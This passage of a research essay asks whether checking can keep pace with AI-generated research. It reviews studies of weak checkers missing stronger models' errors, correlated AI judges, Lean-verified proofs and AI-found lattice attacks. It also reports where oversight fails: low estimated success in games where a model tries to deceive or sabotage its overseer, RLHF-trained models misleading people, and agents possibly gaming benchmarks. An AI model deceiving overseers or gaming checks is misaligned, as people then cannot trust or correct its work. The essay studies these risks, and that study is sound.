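Carlsmith replies that companies also want AIs to do well at other things that are hard to evaluate, such as business strategy and cancer research, so they have a strong incentive to solve the problem in general. He adds that alignment experiments often need less computing power. If capabilities researchers spent another 20% of their original time waiting for large training runs that AI couldn't shorten, their speed-up would fall from 6.9 to 3.1, not far above the 2.7 for alignment research.

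These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. As Carlsmith says, companies might solve the general problem too late, or only with AIs powerful enough to be at greater risk of scheming. He also accepted in the comments that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate. This is one reason he wants developers to be able to slow capabilities research down even if they succeed in automating alignment research.

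### What the view predicts

If this view is right, checking should stay ahead for work that experiments or proofs can settle and fall behind for conceptual work. Research would likely shift towards what people can check. Suppose a team finishes 100 projects a year, 70 of them checkable. If AI lets it do ten times as many checkable projects but the same number of the others, it will finish 730, of which about 96% are checkable. The team would learn much more about how its models score on tests without learning much more about whether it is using the right tests.

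A shift like this would not by itself confirm the view, because it would also happen if AIs were simply better at running experiments than at conceptual thinking. The rate of undetected errors would be more informative. If replication and new tests missed a growing share of the errors in experimental work as models got stronger, experiments would offer less protection than Carlsmith expects. If people with AI help found flaws in conceptual arguments as reliably as in experimental papers, and continued to as models improved, his distinction would matter much less.

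His plan could also fail even if the distinction is sound. Some questions are conceptual when people first have to judge them, but later events or experiments settle them. If oversight methods worked well on questions with known answers but kept leading people to the wrong conclusions on these questions, starting with checkable research would not have taught anyone how to check the rest.

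## Whether stronger models' errors are harder to catch

Checking will fall behind only if detection rates drop as generators improve and better checkers don't make up the difference. Researchers can measure both on problems with known answers. One model solves the problems, a second model checks the solutions without access to the correct answers, and the researchers count how many wrong solutions the second model rejects.

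### Fifteen models checking one another

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, ranging from open models with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, using each as both a generator and a checker of solutions. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on university subjects and 901 that required reasoning about written passages or science questions. Each generator tried every problem 64 times, and the checkers judged a sample of the solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones where possible.

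Most checkers accepted most of the right solutions, whichever model had produced them, but how often they rejected wrong solutions depended on the generator. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. These rates are close to the simple model's invented rates of 70% and 20%. The checker missed 32% of the weak generator's errors and 83% of the strong one's, so the strong generator leaves fewer undetected errors only if it makes less than about 39% as many errors as the weak one.

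A strong generator solves the easy problems, so its errors might be hard to catch only because the remaining problems are hard. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured detection only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share weaknesses, but detection fell for nearly all the checkers, in all three subjects, and under differently worded instructions. It also fell for two checkers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

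The proposed cause is that strong generators make more coherent mistakes. Suppose a problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the first line of a solution omits the negative ones. Every later step can be correct and consistent with the others. Weak generators more often contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or stop without an answer. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for these surface errors, and it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

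### Whether a better checker makes up for it

Models that solve more problems are generally better checkers, but the benefit depends on how hard the problems are. Zhou and colleagues scored each checker by averaging the share of right solutions it accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On problems that models solved 40% to 50% of the time, this score rose almost linearly with the checker's own ability. On problems they solved only 10% to 30% of the time, it levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and hardly rose in the other two subjects.

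Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which works badly when they can't solve it. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected solutions to hard problems, its own working contained a mistake 39% of the time. This method can even do worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right solution. It also accepts a wrong solution that chose the same option it did, which would happen about half the time by chance. If right and wrong solutions count equally, the checker would score 25%, compared with 50% for guessing.

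The same habit may explain part of the fall in detection, because when a checker makes the same mistake as the generator, their answers match. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of coherent reasoning.

Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to make a model a good checker either. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their scores as checkers on those problems differed by about 10 points.

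These results suggest using a weaker generator whose mistakes are easier to see. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the lead was only 2.5 points. Across all the problems in a subject, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. But a developer already using its strongest model as the generator may have no stronger model to check the solutions, and a weaker generator may never solve the problems the developer wanted AI help with.

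An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measured how much a model's accuracy improved after a checker filtered its solutions. Better checkers produced larger improvements, but the same checker improved the accuracy of better generators by less. When a model checked its own work, these two effects opposed each other. The improvement in percentage points showed no steady trend as training compute increased, but with some checking methods, the improvement as a share of the maximum possible kept growing.

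Suppose one model's accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and another's from 90% to 93%. The second gains fewer points, but its errors fall by 30%, compared with 20% for the first. A developer worried about the remaining errors should care more about this relative reduction, which is also the more encouraging figure for checking.

Song and colleagues also found that models can't always perform a check, even when it is a quick one. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models improved noticeably by checking their own work. One of them, Qwen2-72B, went from 9% correct to 26%.

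Even where a model judges better than it produces, the advantage may be temporary. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and the gap usually closed with more training. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real facts. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A checker with this flaw might approve a paper that relies on a refuted result. But remembering facts is a small part of research, so the pattern may not hold for judging an argument.

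Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight succeeds when the checker is much weaker than the model it checks. They rated models on the scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games in 11. When two models debated a question, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, which is a good sign for debate. But with a 400-point gap between the starting judge and the strongest debater, the estimated chance of success was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses. In three games where one model tried to deceive or sabotage and another tried to stop it, the estimates at the same gap ranged from 9% to 14%.

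These estimates already account for models of intermediate strength supervising one another in steps, so they are relevant to the hope that small steps will keep each check manageable. They come from lines fitted to results from models that are now old, and the slopes differed a lot between tasks. They show that oversight can fail when a model is much stronger than its overseer, but they don't give a rate that would apply to alignment research.

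### Newer models as checkers

Zhou and colleagues' experiment used short problems and models that are old by December 2026. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on work closer to research engineering. The models, which could read the code and run their own tests, reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a review of the labels showed that 55 were wrong.

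| Reviewer | Wrong changes rejected, low effort | Wrong changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |

More effort helped Haiku and Opus, and probably Sonnet too. At high effort, the largest model caught only three more wrong changes than the smallest. In most rejections, the reviewers identified the actual defect, and across all settings they rejected only about 9% of the correct changes. Opus reviews cost about 9 cents each on average, so price is not much of an obstacle.

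These rates are low partly because the benchmark's tests had already removed the more obvious errors. They may also be too harsh. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests looked for, and without those 32 the study no longer shows a clear benefit from effort. (Shen's company also develops a tool that uses AI reviewers.)

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly modest advantage for stronger checkers on mathematical proofs. It compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on competition proofs that experts had graded, using the same kind of score as Zhou and colleagues. Average scores ranged from 77% for the weakest checker to 88% for the strongest. The smaller models scored lower mostly because they accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes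 a checker repeated the proof's bad reasoning and approved it, or silently filled a gap in the argument and then credited the proof as complete.

### Asking more than one checker

A developer can use several checkers to catch errors that one would miss, but this helps less when they all miss the same errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected by chance at their level of accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend in a larger set of models. In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong,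 though no public information connects the two.

Models also tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues found this across nine judges, even after controlling for accuracy. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model got 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model got 51%. The evidence that models are becoming more similar comes from multiple-choice questions, where two models that are both wrong have only a few options to choose from.

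In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, updated the picture with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model had to pick the better of two responses, and each agreed with the reference label 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean that they were independent and 1 that they always coincided. For n judges with an average error correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

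n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker open judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items.

Mistakes in the reference labels could explain some of this. Suppose three independent judges each get 5% of the pairs wrong, and 3% of the labels are also wrong. On most of the mislabelled pairs, all three judges would be marked wrong for giving the right answer. They would appear to be about 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.33, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random hardly affected the correlation among the ten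 open judges, but those judges make many more errors of their own. The true correlation between the best models could therefore still be well below 0.56.

Even so, a stronger model's fabrications were hard to catch, both for weaker models and for the stronger model itself. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models can spot fabricated references, and those written by GPT-5.1 were the hardest kind for all three AI checkers, including GPT-5.1. The other two, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, missed the same 30 fabrications. Looking up each reference in a database would avoid this problem, because the result doesn't depend on whether the reference sounds real.

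How the developer combines the verdicts also matters a lot. A majority vote discards an error that only one checker noticed, while pooling all the checkers' findings keeps it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, but together the systems caught 93. Naik and colleagues found a similar gain when they gave a single open model, GPT-OSS-120B, 12 different sets of instructions. The model caught 108 of 140 errors with the strictest set and 137 with all 12 combined. One of the more useful sets made use of the model's habit of silently filling gaps by telling it to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

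Pooling also increases false alarms. Some of the 12 sets of instructions rejected more than a third of the correct proofs, and the psychology test did not measure false alarms. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for research-level proofs written in ordinary language. A checking procedure reduced the number of wrongly accepted proofs, but it also rejected more correct ones and agreed with human graders no more often overall.

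Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, reduced this cost by dividing the job in two. Their system, OSVerify, first searches a proof for possible errors, starting with the whole argument and moving to smaller and smaller parts. A separate step then decides whether each alleged error is real and serious. The second step is easier, which supports the argument made earlier about software security that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. On research-level proofs, an open model shown one wrong and one right proof would rate the wrong one as more suspect 68% of the time. Given two alleged errors, one serious and one false or minor, it would pick out the serious one 90% of the time.

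The researchers used weak models as checkers to imitate a future in which problems are too hard for the checker. They allowed each method to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, voting by GPT-OSS-120B caught 38% of invalid proofs, OSVerify caught 70%, and a version with extra training caught 90%. If one proof in 20 were valid, an expert would have to read about 13 of the proofs that passed voting to find each valid one, compared with 7 for OSVerify and 3 for the trained version. On research-level problems, the methods caught 36%, 58% and 62% of invalid proofs, so even the trained version missed more than a third.

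OSVerify has also found errors that current models missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and OpenAI's Codex reviewed, in which OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof again. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, and OpenAI's own review had missed all of these mistakes.

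The main conclusions of those 11 preprints survived revision. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed human assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. They found no confirmed substantive error in any main result, though the assessments varied in depth. So a strong generator's mistakes can be hard to find and still do little damage. In a safety assessment, the damage would depend on which claim the mistake affected.

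### People as checkers

In one of the first experiments on people working with AI, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let participants discuss difficult questions with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did much better than the assistant alone and much better than they had without it, which suggests that they could often tell when to ignore its advice.

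Training an AI on human approval can make its errors harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF, the standard method of training on human feedback, made models better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more correct. This is direct evidence for the optimisation pressure that Bowkis and colleagues describe, although the models were much weaker than today's.

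AI can help expose errors that experts have missed. Mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review then found errors in 42%. Without the AI-assisted review, researchers would have kept scoring models against a faulty answer key.

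AI reviewers also look in places that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. In one comment, a scientist wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, where the AI had found a problem that, if real, undermined the paper's core data. But in other comments, scientists wrote that they had checked an AI's claim by asking Claude Code, or that nobody had gone through the code by hand. A developer who relies on a person to confirm an AI reviewer's findings may therefore be getting a second AI's opinion instead.

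People seem to be giving each piece of work less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. The amount of code from a typical regular contributor nearly tripled between early 2024 and mid-2026, while human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines. Comment counts are a crude measure of attention, since better code needs fewer comments. Code with signs of AI use also seemed to get less review than other code, but this difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor.

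None of this shows how many more errors people catch in AI research when they have AI help. A randomised trial described in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) should come closer to measuring that, but it has no results yet. Fifty students will each review a manuscript, then some will see AI feedback while the others keep working alone for the same amount of time. The trial will measure how many major problems they find, how many false ones they raise, and whether the feedback leads them to abandon correct judgements.

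### From short problems to long projects

The detection rate falls when the generator improves and the checker stays the same. Results from Zhou and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Iyengar support this. Iyengar found that more of a stronger model's wrong programs pass a fixed set of tests. Whether checkers are catching up is less clear. The 2026 experiments mostly compared checkers on the same work, and found that more effort, varied instructions and a separate search for errors can all raise the detection rate. To learn whether checkers keep pace, researchers would have to pair each new generator with the checkers available at the time and track the detection rate on the same problems.

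Alignment research also takes much longer than solving a competition problem, which could make errors either easier or harder to catch. An early mistake has more work built on it. If an agent drops some test questions in the first week, every later experiment may agree with the first because they all use the same incomplete data. A reviewer who sees only the final paper would find consistent results, much like the coherent but wrong solutions in mathematics.

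A long project also gives people more chances to notice a mistake. A later experiment may fail for no apparent reason, or another team may get a different number. A checker can also rerun an experiment with the missing questions put back, but has only the text when checking a written solution. The 17% detection rate in mathematics could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for a research project.

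Studies with an answer key also leave out an important kind of research error. In the psychology papers, all seven planted errors that every AI system missed were omissions. A reviewer can check a statement against the data, but must know what should have been there to notice an omission. In a new field, with no earlier papers to compare against, people may not know that either.

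## Research that a proof checker, a test or a benchmark can score

In the experiments above, a person or a model had to notice each error. For some research, a computer can apply a fixed rule instead, so subtle errors are no harder to catch than obvious ones. Such research provides the strongest evidence that checking can keep up with better generators, and the clearest cases come from mathematics.

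### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. The author writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the proof. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from axioms, definitions or results it has already accepted, by one of a fixed set of logical rules.

For example, define a whole number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

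1. The numbers m and n are even, so m = a + a and n = b + b for some whole numbers a and b.
2. So m + n = (a + a) + (b + b).
3. Reordering the sum gives m + n = (a + b) + (a + b).
4. Since a + b is a whole number, m + n is even.

In step 3, the proof has to supply the laws of addition that allow the reordering, not just the word "reordering", and the kernel must already have accepted those laws. If the author had written (a + b) + (a + b + 1) by mistake, no law would justify the step, and the kernel would reject the proof.

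A proof with a million steps takes more computing time to check, but every step has to pass the same rules. The coherent but wrong solutions that got past AI checkers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment would fail a proof checker, because it rejects a false step however good the reasoning after it is. In the simple model, the detection rate for invalid proofs would stay close to 100% however capable the generator became. The checker's kernel could have a bug, so careful people also run a second checker that someone else wrote.

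People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the author means to define n as even if n = 2k for some whole number k, but leaves out the 2. Every whole number then counts as even, and the proof checker will accept a proof that 7 is even. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because there are no such primes.

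### Believing a theorem without reading its proof

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved about how many operations it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The usual method takes about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI's theorem applies to a standard theoretical model in which each operation multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. In that model, at least about N√(log N) operations are necessary, and only slightly more are enough.

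The paper has 41 pages, but someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true can read much less. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the formal statement is short. It defines what counts as an operation, how to measure the work in a computation, and the Fourier transform, and Maier found that it matches the paper's theorem. Another result in the paper, about multiplying polynomials, has no formal version.

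Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan had rebuilt the formal proof in about four hours on an Apple computer. Ikesan looked for ways a Lean proof can appear finished when it isn't, such as a gap in the argument, an extra axiom or a shortcut around the kernel, and found none. Ikesan also changed the power of the logarithm in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3 and confirmed that the comparison failed. The rebuild used Lean's own kernel and needed four small patches, so it was not fully independent. Still, one person with a home computer had tested a major result in less time than a specialist would probably need to read the paper.

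OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released the same day, shows how much this can change experts' behaviour. The conjecture held that any two corners of a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, are joined by a fairly short path of edges, one no longer than some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. It matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, which in theory moves from corner to corner in search of the best one.

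The mathematician Gil Kalai started an open online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010, but it neither proved nor disproved the conjecture. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted OpenAI's answer within days. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts wrote, "I have not looked at the proof," but said the Lean certificate was reason enough to believe it.

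Understanding the proof will take longer. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that the mathematician Jesus De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new results on linear programming. The seminar isn't needed to establish that the theorem is true, but it would matter more if people wanted to use the ideas elsewhere or judge what the theorem means outside mathematics.

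Huiberts had to make that second judgement without Lean. The smallest polyhedron in the disproof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI that Huiberts asked, so nobody will meet it in practice. Real simplex programs also don't walk strictly from corner to corner. Many slightly shift the limits of the problem, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a simplex method using such shifts runs in polynomial time. So the theorem doesn't show that the software is slow. Huiberts concludes instead that the shifts now provably make the method faster.

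At a million samples, the Fourier theorem replaces a factor of roughly 20 with one of roughly 4.5, so Maier puts the greatest possible speedup at four or five times. Even that estimate leaves out the time spent moving data around in memory, which dominates the running time of real programs.

### When the formal statement is narrower than the paper

A third OpenAI result from that day concerns multiplying two square matrices, or tables of numbers. With the schoolbook method, doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by 8. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible factor for very large matrices is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. Many researchers had expected about 4.

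The paper's main theorem covers methods that use division, but the formal version doesn't. The formal version also leaves out the paper's lower limit, for every size of table, on the number of multiplications and divisions. Maier, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), explains that leaving out division matters little because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, removing the divisions doesn't change the growth rate. A reader who saw only that the result had "a Lean proof" wouldn't know that division had been left out, and a reader who noticed would need to know Strassen's theorem to decide whether the omission was serious.

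*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026, updated 5 December), an outside audit by Go Check Yourself, went further. It reports rebuilding the whole formal proof and running it through two separately written checkers. The auditors then examined one of the proof's main ingredients, a minimum size for networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. This minimum would be meaningless if no network could do the test, like the theorem about even primes above 2, so the auditors proved in Lean that reasonably small networks can. OpenAI had left a link to ordinary logic circuits out of the formal version, and the auditors proved that too.

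This work required people who know where a formal statement can go wrong, but they didn't have to follow 111 pages of new geometry. Lean could also check their additions.

### The cost of making a proof checkable

Until recently, writing the formal proof was the slow part. In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that it took about 40 hours per textbook page. At that rate, the 41-page Fourier paper would take 1,640 hours and the 111-page matrix paper 4,440, or more than two years of full-time work. Research papers are usually denser than textbooks, so both would probably take longer. Few mathematicians would spend two years making a finished proof easier to check.

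AI has removed much of this cost. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that OpenAI released the formal proof at the same time as the readable one. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, an article on a training company's blog, reports that the Lean verification took 17 hours and estimates that formal proof has become roughly 10,000 times cheaper. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact factor, because a textbook page is hard to compare with a whole research result.

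According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster, from a competing team, announced progress on the same problem hours before OpenAI and also had Lean-verified proofs.

AI can make proofs easier to check as well as to produce, because it can write the formal version that a proof checker needs. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers may share the generator's blind spots, but that matters much less here. Even if the same AI writes both the original proof and the formal version, with the same blind spots, the proof checker's kernel will still reject an invalid step, so the AI only has to be good enough to find a formal proof that passes.

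### Proofs without a formal version

OpenAI also releases proofs that nobody has formalised, and these have a worse record. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them for errors less than 24 hours later. According to Maier, all three were unformalised papers in algebraic geometry, and the cause was a sign error (a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse).

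Three in 722 is about 0.4%, but that counts only what people found on the first day. OpenAI calls the collection "raw research data" and warns that unformalised results may contain errors. Further checks can find more, as OSVerify did in the 11 OpenAI preprints described earlier.

A single sign error invalidated three manuscripts. The proof checker's kernel can't miss this kind of mistake, as a tired reader might. By contrast, the ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August, on problems open for at least a decade, each came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Their main claims held up in the human assessments described earlier.

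People can also check a proof by finding another proof of the same result. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. By the end of November, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof, Houxi Lü had extended the key step, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had obtained the result for every number system to which it could apply. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam also showed that this kind of argument can never do better than 9/4, which a bare certificate wouldn't have shown.

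That took up to two months and the attention of several specialists, on a result famous enough to attract them. They seem unlikely to do the same for all 372 problems. Informal checking therefore depends on how many experts are interested, and that is where a large volume of AI-made research would strain it most.

### Correct theorems about cryptography

Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography is closer to safety research, because people had to decide what correct theorems meant for systems already in use. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Some problems about these grids seem very hard even for quantum computers, so engineers have built new encryption on them. The most efficient schemes use grids with extra algebraic structure.

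An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these structured grids much faster than expected. Lean could check the proofs, but it couldn't determine whether the encryption used by a bank or a messaging service was still safe.

Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November 2026, and they published an assessment two weeks later. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack doesn't come close to breaking the current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. At the sizes those standards use, it needs far more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical.

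To see why the theorem alone didn't settle this, let n be the size of each structured part of the grid. With the number of parts fixed, the attack's running time grows like:

n^(c × log n)

The growth rate does not determine the constant c. The standards use n = 256, whose logarithm in base 2 is 8. If c were 1, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, which would be alarming, but if c were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴, which nobody could ever run. CIRG therefore had to estimate the actual number of operations, and found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards.

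Also, the theorem describes the attack's advantage as n grows, but engineers make the standards more secure by adding more parts and keeping n at 256. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advised people who already use these schemes to do nothing for now, since changing keys in a hurry could introduce worse mistakes. Ryan expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the results mean for the standards.

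On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, said it remained confident in them but urged organisations to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers. But CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and nobody can derive from the theorem by how much. The group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one advance can't break them all, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a scheme.

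The cryptographers used AI models in this part of the checking too, to optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. Some of the reassurance therefore depends on AI work that has no Lean proof.

Anthropic also found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers, and no better attack on unstructured lattice schemes using quantum computers. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured schemes are secure, partly because other results in the collection strengthen their foundations. But a failed search doesn't prove that a scheme is secure, and its value as evidence depends on how hard the searcher tried. The group therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each. A safety assessment relies on the same kind of evidence when researchers look for dangerous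 behaviour in a model and don't find it.

### Software that passes its tests

Software tests are another easy check, but they establish less than a Lean proof, which covers every case in its statement. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with the right answer, so tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose.

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has an 82% chance of passing 20 tests on random inputs, and a 5% chance of passing 300. More tests help catch errors like this, but not errors on a kind of input that the tests never include. In the invented deception paper, for example, the scoring script dropped every question that the model declined to answer. If the test data contained no such questions, the script would pass however many tests were run.

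Passing tests also leaves out much of what a maintainer, the person responsible for a piece of software, wants to know before accepting a change:

- whether the change solves the problem in the original request or only the cases in the tests
- whether it opens a security hole or slows something else down
- whether other people will be able to understand and modify it later
- whether the project already has code that does the same thing

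Developers can also automatically test some other qualities of code, such as its speed and whether it contains known kinds of security hole. Whether a stranger will understand the code next year is a matter of judgment, and a maintainer who gets it wrong may have to deal with the resulting problems for a long time.

The stricter tests for the Django changes that Shen and colleagues used caught errors that the benchmark's tests had missed. But they may also have required behaviour that some of the original requests didn't, which made it less clear whether a failed test meant an error. Somebody had to reread the request to decide what the person who made it wanted, just as somebody has to compare a formal statement with the theorem that a mathematician had in mind.

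### Alignment failures with a score

Chen and colleagues tried to give alignment research the same advantage. Their agents worked on problems that already had public benchmarks: deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a training method achieved:

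(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The total score was the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n results. Uneven progress lowers the score. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

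Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, and could read each other's results. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap:

| Failure | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
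| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

The agents could have reached these scores by exploiting quirks of the benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark for each failure from them. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. An AI auditor then tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns with each model, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison. This last test is the cleanest, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further, but had not used the conversations to choose anything.

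The hidden tests were worth the trouble. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the resulting method didn't generalise.

### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight people proposed 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, for example, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%.

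Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair contest. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, so some of their lead is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise moved each score by about 3 points, the top score would probably be around 8 points too high. An error of that size couldn't explain the 57-point gap on jailbreaks, but it could explain much of the 14-point gap on sycophancy, where the agents reached 26% and the best human idea reached 12%.

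The agents could try so many methods because each one took about 30 minutes to train on a single GPU and then received a score without any human reading it. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the GPUs. The researchers earned $150 an hour.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. With a good score to aim at, the agents didn't seem to need people to tell them where to start, though people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks.

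### From small models to production

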